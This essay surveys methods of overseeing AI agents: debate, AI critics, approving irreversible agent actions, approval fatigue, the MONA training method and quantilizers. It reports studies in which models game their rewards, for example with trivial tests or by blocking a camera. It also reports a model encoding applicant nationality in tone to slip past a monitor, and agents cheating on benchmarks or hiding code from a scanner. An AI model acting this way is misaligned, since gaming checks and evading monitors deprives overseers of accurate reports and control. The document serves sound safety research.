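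Those judges lacked a text that the debaters could quote. An overseer of a novel proposal more often lacks the skill to follow the argument, and the evidence that debate helps in that case is weaker. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The judges were more accurate with debate than with advice from a single AI that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But on tasks where the judge lacked ability rather than information, such as mathematics, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

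A dishonest debater can also exploit the length of an argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020) call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one mistake, the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say which step is wrong. A judge with time to check only ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. A proof checker solves this problem by checking every step, but few arguments outside mathematics are precise enough for one.

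An AI critic is a simpler form of help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find mistakes in AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticism to that of human contractors 63% of the time. The critic also invented some bugs, but contractors who worked with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone and found about as many real ones.

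Wen and colleagues note that few studies of AI assistance had tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind an overseer most needs help with. The judges who accepted the false argument about null characters did so even with a reference answer in front of them, which is concerning. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers focus too much on technical validity and, compared with experts, too little on novelty.

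Asking several AI reviewers helps only if someone handles their disagreements well. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment consulted several outside review tools. One tool recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised heavily, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An overseer should therefore choose the reviewers and decide how to combine their verdicts before seeing any verdicts. The overseer should also ask each reviewer for its most serious objection and the evidence for it. The agents' own reviews had included the objections that the human experts thought decisive, but had listed them among many minor ones.

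## Approving a software agent's irreversible step

Debates and AI critics take time, which an overseer often doesn't have. AI agents now work in real email accounts, company databases and live software, and many ask for permission before certain steps. The agent shows what it is about to do, such as pay a refund or delete a folder, and the overseer must let it proceed or intervene. If nobody can undo the step, the overseer can't try it out before committing to it.

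### When a step counts as reversible

An overseer needs to know how reliably a step can be undone, because being able to undo it makes a false approval less harmful. In the earlier example, approving a sound action gained 10 and approving an unsound one lost 90, so the overseer had to be 90% sure. If someone can reverse the unsound action and keep the total loss to 5, the threshold falls to 5/(10 + 5), or 33%. But if the reversal works only four times in five, the average loss is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 90 = 22, and the threshold is 22/32, or 69%.

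*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can take back. It counts a change as fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever restores that state already has the authority to do so, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A message sent to a customer fails the last condition even if the sender later deletes it.

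*Revisable by Design* (2026) also calls an action irreversible if making up for it would be prohibitively expensive. *POLAR* (2026) describes software that, before an agent takes a step, looks for later actions that would reverse it. The software gives the step a lower score if those actions would only partly make up for it, and zero if the step uses something up for good or has effects outside the system.

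Undoing a step can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes someone else had made after the agent's edit. In another, deleting a database table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent touched it, but also erased a row added to the table since.

People can also disagree about how reversible a step is. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents use. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might notice the change, which depends on both the tool and where the agent is working.

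### An AI supervisor with one chance to intervene

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well AI models decide whether to let an agent proceed. They simulated the back office of an online shop, where small AI models handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. Five kinds of action were irreversible: paying a refund, cancelling an order, sending an email, adjusting the stock and declaring the task finished. Before each one, a second AI model, the supervisor, was shown everything the agent had done so far and the action it was about to take, but not whether the run would end well. The supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action with one of its own. It could intervene only once in a run, and an average run had 17 of these decisions.

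When a run succeeds after a supervisor intervenes, the agent might have recovered anyway. To account for this, the researchers restored the simulation to its exact state before the step, carried out the supervisor's action, and let the same agent finish the task five times. Then they restored that state, repeated the agent's own action, and let it finish five more times, which they call a placebo. The effect of the intervention is the difference between the two success rates.

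In a related test, models reviewed failed runs and proposed one correction each. One agent had failed because it did not send a customer a complete email about compensation. When a model replaced that email, the agent succeeded in all five replays, compared with one in five when it repeated its original action. Another model instead changed the amount of a refund, and the agent failed all five replays, although it succeeded in three of five with the original refund. Without the replays of the original action, which served as a placebo, the refund correction would have looked useless rather than harmful.

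For the live test, Canale and Soulis used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success.

| Supervisor | Failing runs it never interrupted (of 62) | Rise in success rate on failing runs | Good runs it interrupted (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 45.5 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 35.5 points | 1 |
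| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 32.9 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 30.6 points | 3 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run but rescued fewer than half of them. Interrupting good runs did no harm on average. The supervisor had usually just sent a refund or email in place of the agent's, and the agent still completed the task. Interruptions may do more harm in real work, for example if a supervisor stops an agent halfway through moving a database.

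Most of the test runs were failing, which is unlikely to be true of a useful agent's runs. If only 5% of runs were heading for failure and Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened at the same rates, about six in ten of its interventions would interrupt good work. That may be acceptable when an interruption wastes a minute, but not when it stops a production line.

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at correcting failed runs afterwards, but had the weakest results as a live supervisor. On failing runs, 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, often early in the run. This used up its only intervention in the run, so the agent could still make the mistake later. None of the other three models that took both tests showed a clear gap, so the problem may be specific to this model. Even so, an overseer should test a supervisor on live decisions before relying on it.

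These results provide little evidence about novel actions. The agents were making unintentional mistakes in routine work, and the supervisor could compare each refund with company policy. There may be no policy to compare a novel step with. And no one can replay a step taken in a real account to find out what would have happened otherwise.

### What the agent knows and what the supervisor wants

Even a careful supervisor can make the wrong decision if the agent has information that she lacks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a chief executive with no technical background who supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to refactor (reorganise the code of) the company's login software. It has read the code and found a hidden timing fault that the change would expose, causing some logins to fail at busy times. The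 executive can't see the fault. She knows how much she values reliability compared with performance, but the agent lacks that information.

Suppose that she puts reliability first, so that the refactoring is worth 430 to her if it is clean and −840 if it exposes a fault. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault. Its expected value is then

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49,

so she lets it go ahead and the logins fail. By the approval threshold, she should approve if she is more than 840/(430 + 840), or about 66%, sure that the change is sound, and she is 70% sure. If she had put the chance of a fault at 40%, the expected value would have been −78. She would then have refused any such refactoring put to her, including a clean one worth 430. Her reasoning is sensible in both cases, but she lacks the one fact that matters.

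The agent can't safely decide for her, because it estimates a 50% chance that she would want the change despite the fault. Tong's model assigns a penalty of 100 to asking her, for the time and interruption. If the agent expects her to approve whatever it asks, it has no reason to incur this penalty and goes ahead without asking.

The overseer and the agent can avoid this outcome if both understand that the agent asks only when it has found a fault. The overseer then learns of the fault from the request and stops the change, however unlikely she had thought a fault was. Avoiding a loss of 840 is easily worth the 100 it costs to ask.

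If an agent asks for approval before every irreversible step, the overseer can't tell from a request whether the agent has found a specific problem. One solution is for the agent to ask for routine confirmation before each irreversible step and to give a distinct warning when it has found a specific problem.

The model assumes that the agent wants the best outcome for both itself and the overseer. An agent that is gaming its specification has a reason to withhold the warning, and its explanations may also be unreliable. The model also assumes that the agent knows whether the step is harmful. The agent may not know this about a novel step, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the step is safe.

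### Approval from fatigue

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle agents' requests and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% reported reading requests carefully, 34% skimming them and 21% approving by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described having a deadline three hours away and not reading anything the agent produced.

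The study also cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. But approvals given out of tiredness look the same in the records as considered ones. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a sign that the user wants the agent to stop asking.

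The survey results are mildly encouraging for novel actions. About 64% of respondents said they check unexpected requests more closely, and 77% said they do so for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But respondents were describing their own behaviour and may have overstated how careful they are.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved the overreaching ones 40% of the time. About a third of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

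A second group decided only on actions that an AI reviewer had referred to them, and approved 46% of the seven. A third group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" 81% of the time. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the request.

This experiment gives no evidence that fewer requests make people more careful. People in the third group received about 11 requests each, compared with 18 for those who decided on everything. The comparison is slightly unfair to the third group because people who had chosen "never" for a category were not asked about it, which left the more permissive people to answer. Some approvals may also have been what people wanted. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.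 The session involved no real accounts and lasted about 11 minutes, so weeks of tedious approvals can't explain the results.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people become worse overseers the longer they do the job. As an automated system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice, and they are least prepared to step in when a rare failure requires it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Agents make oversight harder still because they produce plans and actions faster than anyone can study them.

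Training can make this worse. A tired overseer tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers train the agent on these approvals as signs of success, it will produce more such summaries, and the overseer will have even less reason to look closely. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports part of this argument, since training on imitated approval made wrong answers more convincing.

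Much of the evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' paper comes from older kinds of automation, studies of chatbot users and developers' accounts of their own experience. It is still uncertain how quickly people lose the ability to oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent while it acts. But people may be adapting to some extent, since Anthropic has found that experienced users approve more steps automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

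The paper's most useful proposal is to plant known errors among the agent's requests and count how many the overseer catches. Unlike an approval rate, this measures false approvals directly. The paper also proposes that overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, rotate between tasks, and not approve work they stand to gain from.

### Matching approval to risk and reversibility

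An international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to guidance on managing agents, with contributors from 13 countries. Because people cannot approve every step of a long task, the guidance recommends that they make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Between these points, overseers can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help. They can require fewer approvals as the agent proves reliable.

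The law offers overseers less help. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026) argue that the oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act are poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. The EU has also delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The Singapore guidance fits the evidence fairly well. It reserves people's attention for the steps where a mistake would be hardest to repair, and it keeps approval requests rare enough that people take them seriously. But it offers little help with a step that belongs to a low-risk category but takes a form nobody has seen before.

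Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a slow sales report. The agent notices that the system keeps records for a year and proposes changing the setting to 30 days. Changing a setting is routine and can be reversed in seconds, so a rule that approves actions by category would probably allow it. That night the system deletes 11 months of records. The report is now fast, but restoring the old setting doesn't bring the records back.

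The agent's good record would not have helped, because it came from ordinary edits. A rule requiring extra caution with unfamiliar commands would not have helped either. Waghmare and Sufi's software puts any action it doesn't recognise in the least reversible class, which is sensible for a new tool, but here the agent is using a familiar tool in a new way. The Singapore government's framework for agents comes closest to helping, because it lists outlier behaviour among the reasons to require human approval. Somebody still has to decide what counts as an outlier, and by most measures this edit looks normal.

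An overseer could catch the problem by asking what the step will do and whether anyone could undo it. A person who knows the company would see within a minute that the edit deletes records. The overseer could then make the step reversible, for instance by copying the records first or having the system hide them for a month before deleting them. Either precaution would let the overseer test the change and restore the records if it went wrong.

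Asking people about every unfamiliar step would bring back the fatigue, because agents often combine ordinary commands in slightly new ways. Quantilizers are designed to make an AI unlikely to take very unusual actions at all. AI supervisors could help decide which steps people need to review. In Canale and Soulis' test, the small, openly available DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did about as well as any other model, so checking every irreversible step need not require a large model. But Canale and Soulis had told the supervisors which actions were irreversible, whereas the supervisor in the sales-report example would first have to notice that the edit leads to a deletion.

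## MONA: training an AI to take only steps its overseer can see the point of

An overseer who checks an agent's steps one at a time can miss a plan that does harm only when several steps combine. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such plans because it credits early steps for later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Google DeepMind, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that withholds this credit. The training is myopic, or short-sighted, in that it evaluates each step separately. Any foresight has to come from the overseer, who approves a step based on how useful it seems likely to be later.

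In *single-step gaming*, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates it highly. In *multi-step gaming*, the AI follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. For example, an AI might write easy tests for itself, then bad code that passes them. MONA targets only multi-step gaming, but it is supposed to work even when the overseer wouldn't recognise the gaming.

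### Christiano's approval-directed agents

MONA builds on an idea that Paul Christiano published in 2014. An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, then takes the action with the highest rating. If it played chess, it would choose moves its overseer thinks are good, even when it could find better ones. Christiano accepted that its decisions would be no better than its own judgement or the overseer's, whichever was worse.

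In return, he expected mistakes to do less damage. An overseer who rated actions lazily would probably get a lazy assistant and soon notice, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it energetically and hide the problem. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* similarly argues that an approval-directed AI would not lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to. The essay adds that this "sounds much simpler than it is".

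### The two training objectives

Suppose a task has *T* steps. At step *i* the AI faces a situation *sᵢ*, takes an action *aᵢ* and receives a reward *r*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to choose the action that maximises

*r*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + E[ Σ *γ*^(*j* − *i*) · *r*(*sⱼ*, *aⱼ*) ].

The sum covers every later step *j*, from *i* + 1 to *T*. E is the average over the ways the task might go if the AI continues, and *γ* is a number from 0 to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less.

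MONA trains the AI to maximise

*rᴵ*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + *rᴬ*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*).

Here *rᴵ* is the immediate reward for the step, and *rᴬ* is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula does not include any reward the AI earns later.

Suppose an AI writes tests and then code, earning up to 0.1 for correct tests and up to 1 for code that passes them. Thorough tests and trivial ones both earn the full 0.1, but its code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. With *γ* equal to 1, ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the trivial ones with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the AI learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits both with 0.1, so the AI has no reason to switch to trivial tests.

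Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point by tracing causes and effects. An AI has an incentive to control something only if doing so could raise a reward used to train the action it is choosing. In ordinary training, an early action is also trained on later rewards, which it can raise by changing the situations the AI will face, so the AI has an incentive to arrange those situations. MONA removes that incentive by not using later rewards to train the early action. The proof also shows that the AI still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now, for instance by making a human rater expect good results.

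### Easy tests, biased loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards in each. In two of the settings, the AI was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024.

In the first setting, the AI wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second language model graded the tests for correctness but did not check whether they covered the problem properly. The researchers prompted the AI to be a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

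After about 500 training steps, the ordinary AI was gaming its rewards heavily. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA-trained AI sorted the list. The ordinary AI earned higher rewards in training than the MONA-trained one, but scored lower on held-out tests.

The graders never rewarded the MONA-trained AI for covering the problem well, so its better tests probably reflect habits the model already had, which ordinary training wore away. The AI sometimes tried gaming strategies during MONA training, but the training did not reinforce them.

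The second setting used invented loan applications. The AI summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention or hint of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so an AI that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

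The ordinary AI scored almost perfectly and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One Welsh applicant's expenses left her $355 a year, and the AI described her debts as very low relative to her income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that she had "very little disposable income". Such changes greatly lowered the ordinary AI's score but made no difference to the MONA-trained AI's score, which was about 0.4.

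The reward for correct loan decisions was enough to teach the ordinary AI to signal nationality through tone, even without the monitor's penalty for mentioning it. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed that penalty, rewarding the AI for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a simple computer game on a four-by-four grid. The AI was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, but the AI earned a point for every box. By blocking the camera with one box, it could get both into the hole. Ordinary training taught it to do this. MONA taught it to push in only one box. Even when an AI started out blocking the camera every time, MONA trained it to stop.

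These results are good evidence that removing credit for later rewards can prevent multi-step gaming, since the AIs had the same feedback under both methods. They don't show how often this would help in practice, because the researchers designed the settings to make gaming profitable and easy to spot. The two language-model tasks also had only two steps each.

A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two AIs bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The AIs tried several secret signals, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to show that they could afford to pay more than usual. But they always went back to competing, so there was no gaming for MONA to prevent.

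### An overseer that has to be trained

In the camera game, the approval was calculated from how well a perfectly behaved player would do from each position. A real overseer has nothing so reliable. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and found that the AI could still learn the task without gaming, though when the errors were large, it had to look more than one step ahead.

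In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), the independent researcher Nathan Heath tried a less perfect overseer. Heath first checked the original results using data the DeepMind team had released. The ordinary AI blocked the camera and gamed the score in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA-trained AI never gamed the score and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. This confirms the published analysis, but it is weaker than a full replication because Heath did not repeat the original training.

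He then replaced the perfect approval with two small models trained on examples. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of gaming, and approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run with this kind of approval, the AI never gamed, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

Heath points out that the absence of gaming is not very reassuring, because an AI that fails at nearly everything will fail at gaming too. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he ran most of his set-ups only once. The overseer had also learned from examples of gaming, so the experiment didn't test the case where MONA is most useful, which is when the overseer doesn't know what gaming looks like.

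### Six ways to form approval

The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the step. Otherwise the AI could earn approval by arranging the result, and the incentive for multi-step gaming would return.

This happened when Farquhar and colleagues changed the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model (one no longer being trained), let the copy decide on the loan, and used its score as approval. Training was still short-sighted, and the AI had no later decisions of its own to prepare for. But because approval now depended on the copy's simulated decision, the AI learned to influence that decision by putting nationality into the tone of the summary.

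The paper describes six ways to form approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer forms approval | What the AI can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps that help the overseer's own plan | Rules out steps that only the AI could follow up |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on | Plans the overseer can judge but couldn't have made | The AI may persuade the overseer that a bad step is good |
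| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market | Plans that only the predictor understands | The predictor may foresee a high score without saying that it comes from gaming |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | Steps that turn out to help the overseer, even if nobody knows why | The AI may steer the overseer into completing its gaming |
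| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Nearly anything that works in the simulator | Most incentives for gaming return |
| Lets the AI finish the task for real and uses the result | Anything ordinary training can teach | The same as ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that the best choice will often be to predict how useful a step will be if the AI carries on. They used this approach in their main experiments, and it takes advantage of the fact that judging a plan is often easier than making one. Traders in a prediction market may together know more than the overseer, but in the loan example they could spot nationality in the summary, correctly forecast a high score, and never mention that the decision would be biased.

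The first three forms rely on predictions and the last three on results. Explanations fit with the first three. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that an AI may explain why its action is valuable before the overseer rates it. An AI trained this way gains from an unusual step only if the overseer sees its point, so it has a reason to explain itself clearly. It also has a reason to be persuasive when it is wrong, and Wen and colleagues' experiment showed how persuasive a wrong AI can become.

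Basing approval on simulated results is risky, because once those results feed into training, the simulation is no longer a held-out test. Developers who keep retraining an AI until its proposals pass a particular simulation face a similar problem, even if they never use the simulation's score as a reward. An overseer can still simulate a finished proposal before using it, since that doesn't affect what the AI has learned.

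An overseer who judges actions by their predicted effects can still look at some actual results. In the discussion under the blog post, one of MONA's designers suggests letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This would prevent many careless mistakes while giving the AI little opportunity to prepare a deception.

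### Why MONA would probably miss Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA-trained AI will not learn good strategies that nobody can understand. They write that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach under MONA. An overseer would have had to approve of such a move during training, and even expert commentators took Move 37 for a mistake.

In the earlier chess example, an overseer who imagines finishing the game themselves would give the AI's strange move a 30% chance of winning and the plainer move 60%, so MONA would teach the AI to play the plainer one. An overseer who assumes the AI will play on should prefer the strange move, but only if they can tell how well the AI would follow it up.

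MONA can still train an AI to play better than its overseer. Suppose an expert usually makes a move from which she wins 60% of the time, and overlooks one from which she would win 70%. An AI that copies her will make her usual move, but a MONA-trained AI will learn the better one if she can judge positions accurately when she sees them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as copying an expert when approval correctly predicts how the expert would do from then on, and that it finds the best possible strategy when approval is perfect.

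MONA could therefore train an AI to play Move 37 if the overseer were good enough. Today a Go player could delegate approval to KataGo, which rates the move highly. But an AI trained to get high ratings from KataGo might also find moves that KataGo overrates.

Researchers disagree about how often a good enough overseer will exist. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who criticised short-sighted training in 2020, doubts that people can approve strategies they would not have thought of. They would have to predict the consequences, which is usually much harder than waiting to see them. For example, an overseer may not know whether an agent's email to a customer was a good idea until the customer replies. Ordinary training can wait for the reply before giving the email credit, but under MONA the overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it.

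The usual answer is to give the overseer the team of AI assistants that Christiano proposes. A strategy could then surprise every person involved and still make sense to the overseer and assistants together. But the evidence on debate and AI critics is too mixed to rely on this.

MONA in effect rules out a whole class of strategies in advance, and this will sometimes exclude good ones. It would only have made AlphaGo weaker, because the reward in Go is for winning, which is exactly what people want. MONA makes more sense when the reward may be wrong and a bad strategy could do serious harm. An AI trained with MONA will also usually score lower on the measure used in training, so a developer who compares two systems on that measure alone would pick the one that games it.

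### Gaming in a single step

MONA does not prevent an undesired action that earns its reward immediately. In the programming experiment, the AI sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers had penalised long programs, which kept this trick from increasing the AI's reward, but MONA itself would not have stopped it. The agent that sped up a sales report by shortening how long the system kept records also needed only one step. An overseer who thought only about the report would have approved that step.

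Farquhar and colleagues argue that this is still progress, because a single step gives an AI fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation and usually does less harm. How much less depends on what counts as a step, since an agent that can write and run a whole program in one step can do a great deal before anyone judges it. The paper recommends steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable damage. For a very capable AI, the steps might have to be very small.

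Developers can also compromise by counting real rewards for the next few steps and relying on approval after that. In the camera game, looking further ahead made the AI better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the AI could look further ahead before it began to do so. A developer would rarely know in advance how many steps an AI needs to game a task.

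### Short-sighted training and far-sighted agents

Ngo's other main objection is that short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted AI. Language models learn to predict one small piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. An AI trained with MONA could likewise have picked up plans and goals from its earlier training on human writing. It might choose a step in order to commit later versions of itself to one of those goals, even though MONA doesn't reward this.

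Farquhar and colleagues call this concern reasonable, though they don't think MONA will necessarily produce such an AI. Their proof covers what training rewards, not the goals an AI ends up with. Their experiments offer little evidence either way, because a model that handles two-step tasks has few chances to reveal a long-term goal.

Even without hidden goals, an agent can take a series of steps that each look sensible to the overseer but together end badly. Suppose an agent gradually takes over more of a company's reporting, and managers approve each change because it saves time. Eventually they may have no independent way to check its work. MONA removes the incentive to plan this, but the agent could still do it by accident if every step looks like the best one available. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent is much less likely to reach such an outcome by accident than by deliberate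 optimisation. That seems right, but it is a judgement about the real world that they have not proved.

Looking less far ahead doesn't always reduce an AI's score. In a small invented problem in the paper, an AI that considers only the next step earns 91, while one that considers two steps earns −91, because the short-sighted AI happens to start down the better path. A short-sighted AI could also happen to start down a path that leads to gaming its score.

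### Whether to use it now

In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on their current systems, and to try better monitoring first. Those systems were fairly weak and did mostly low-stakes work, and developers could usually notice gaming and correct the reward.

It made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. For example, an agent trained to make money might start emailing ransomware, and a simple scanner might detect the malicious code. If the developer then penalizes the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing by compressing the code unless the overseer sees some reason to approve of the compression.

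The reasons for waiting have weakened since then. Agents now act in real accounts, and the CheatBench results show that leading models still cheat. Google also accidentally penalized written reasoning, which led to more hidden shortcuts. This is much like the danger in the ransomware example.

But MONA isn't the obvious remedy. An overseer could recognise much of the cheating in recent tests, such as opening a file that holds the answers, from a record of the agent's steps. Better monitoring would catch many of these actions, and MONA would help only if its overseer disapproved of them too. Nobody seems to have published a test of MONA on a 2026 model doing long, realistic work, so people outside the leading companies can't say how much less capable MONA would make such a model.

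The case for MONA is strongest where an AI helps decide how people will judge its later work, for example by writing tests, summarising evidence or configuring a monitor. Even if the rest of training rewards real results, a developer could train those steps on approval alone, so that the AI gains nothing by making later checks easier to pass.

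## Quantilizers and pessimistic agents: refusing the unprecedented by design

MONA needs an overseer who can see why each step is useful. Two older proposals require less of the overseer because they limit how far an AI may depart from what trusted people do. The AI then mostly avoids strange actions, whether or not anyone can judge them.

### Drawing from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by score, and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. An ordinary optimiser instead takes the highest-scoring action it can find. With *q* = 0.01, a developer could approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 actions from the base distribution and picking one of the ten best at random.

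MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market. An optimiser might crash the market along the way, because nothing in its goal counts against a crash. Traders' ordinary decisions rarely crash a market, so a quantilizer based on them probably wouldn't either.

Taylor proved a limit on the harm. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The best fraction has a total probability of *q*, and the quantilizer scales this up to 1 by dividing by *q*. Every other action gets zero. So for every action

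*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*.

Now let *h*(*a*) be any harm that the score leaves out, where *h* is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) *h*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, which makes it attractive for novel actions.

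The limit can be too weak. Suppose people stumble on a harmful loophole once in 1,000 actions, and it gets the highest score. An optimiser would use it every time, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would use it one time in ten, which is still far too often if the harm is disastrous.

A move like AlphaGo's move 37 shows the trade-off. The network trained on human games gave that move a probability of 1 in 10,000. The table covers the case where the score ranks the move first.

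| *q* | Highest chance of playing the move | Limit on expected harm, compared with the base distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0.01% | the same |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 1% | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10,000 times |

An overseer who wants the quantilizer to play the move with certainty has to accept a guarantee 10,000 times weaker than that of imitation, which hardly matters in Go but would matter a great deal in a chemical plant.

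These figures depend heavily on the base distribution. KataGo gives the same move a probability of about a quarter before it searches, so a quantilizer based on KataGo could play it every time with *q* = 0.25. Its expected harm would then be at most four times KataGo's, but the overseer would have to trust KataGo's usual play instead of people's.

### Hidden benefits and repeated choices

The proof assumes that the score leaves out only harms. Suppose half of a person's usual actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so the hidden effects average to zero. If the harmful half scores slightly higher, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 chooses only from that half and does 1,000 in harm every time. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

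*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization offers the best guarantee when the score may greatly overrate an action but can underrate it only by a limited amount. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or taking the top-scoring action.

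Repeated choices are another weakness. Suppose an AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell a share, and the base distribution is a fair coin toss. With *q* = 0.5 at each decision, the AI can always take whichever option scores higher, so it can follow any sequence with certainty. The base distribution would produce a particular sequence of 20 decisions about once in a million tries. If that sequence does harm, the AI may be a million times more likely than the base distribution to cause that harm, even though each decision was at most twice as likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids the problem, but requires the AI to generate and score them.

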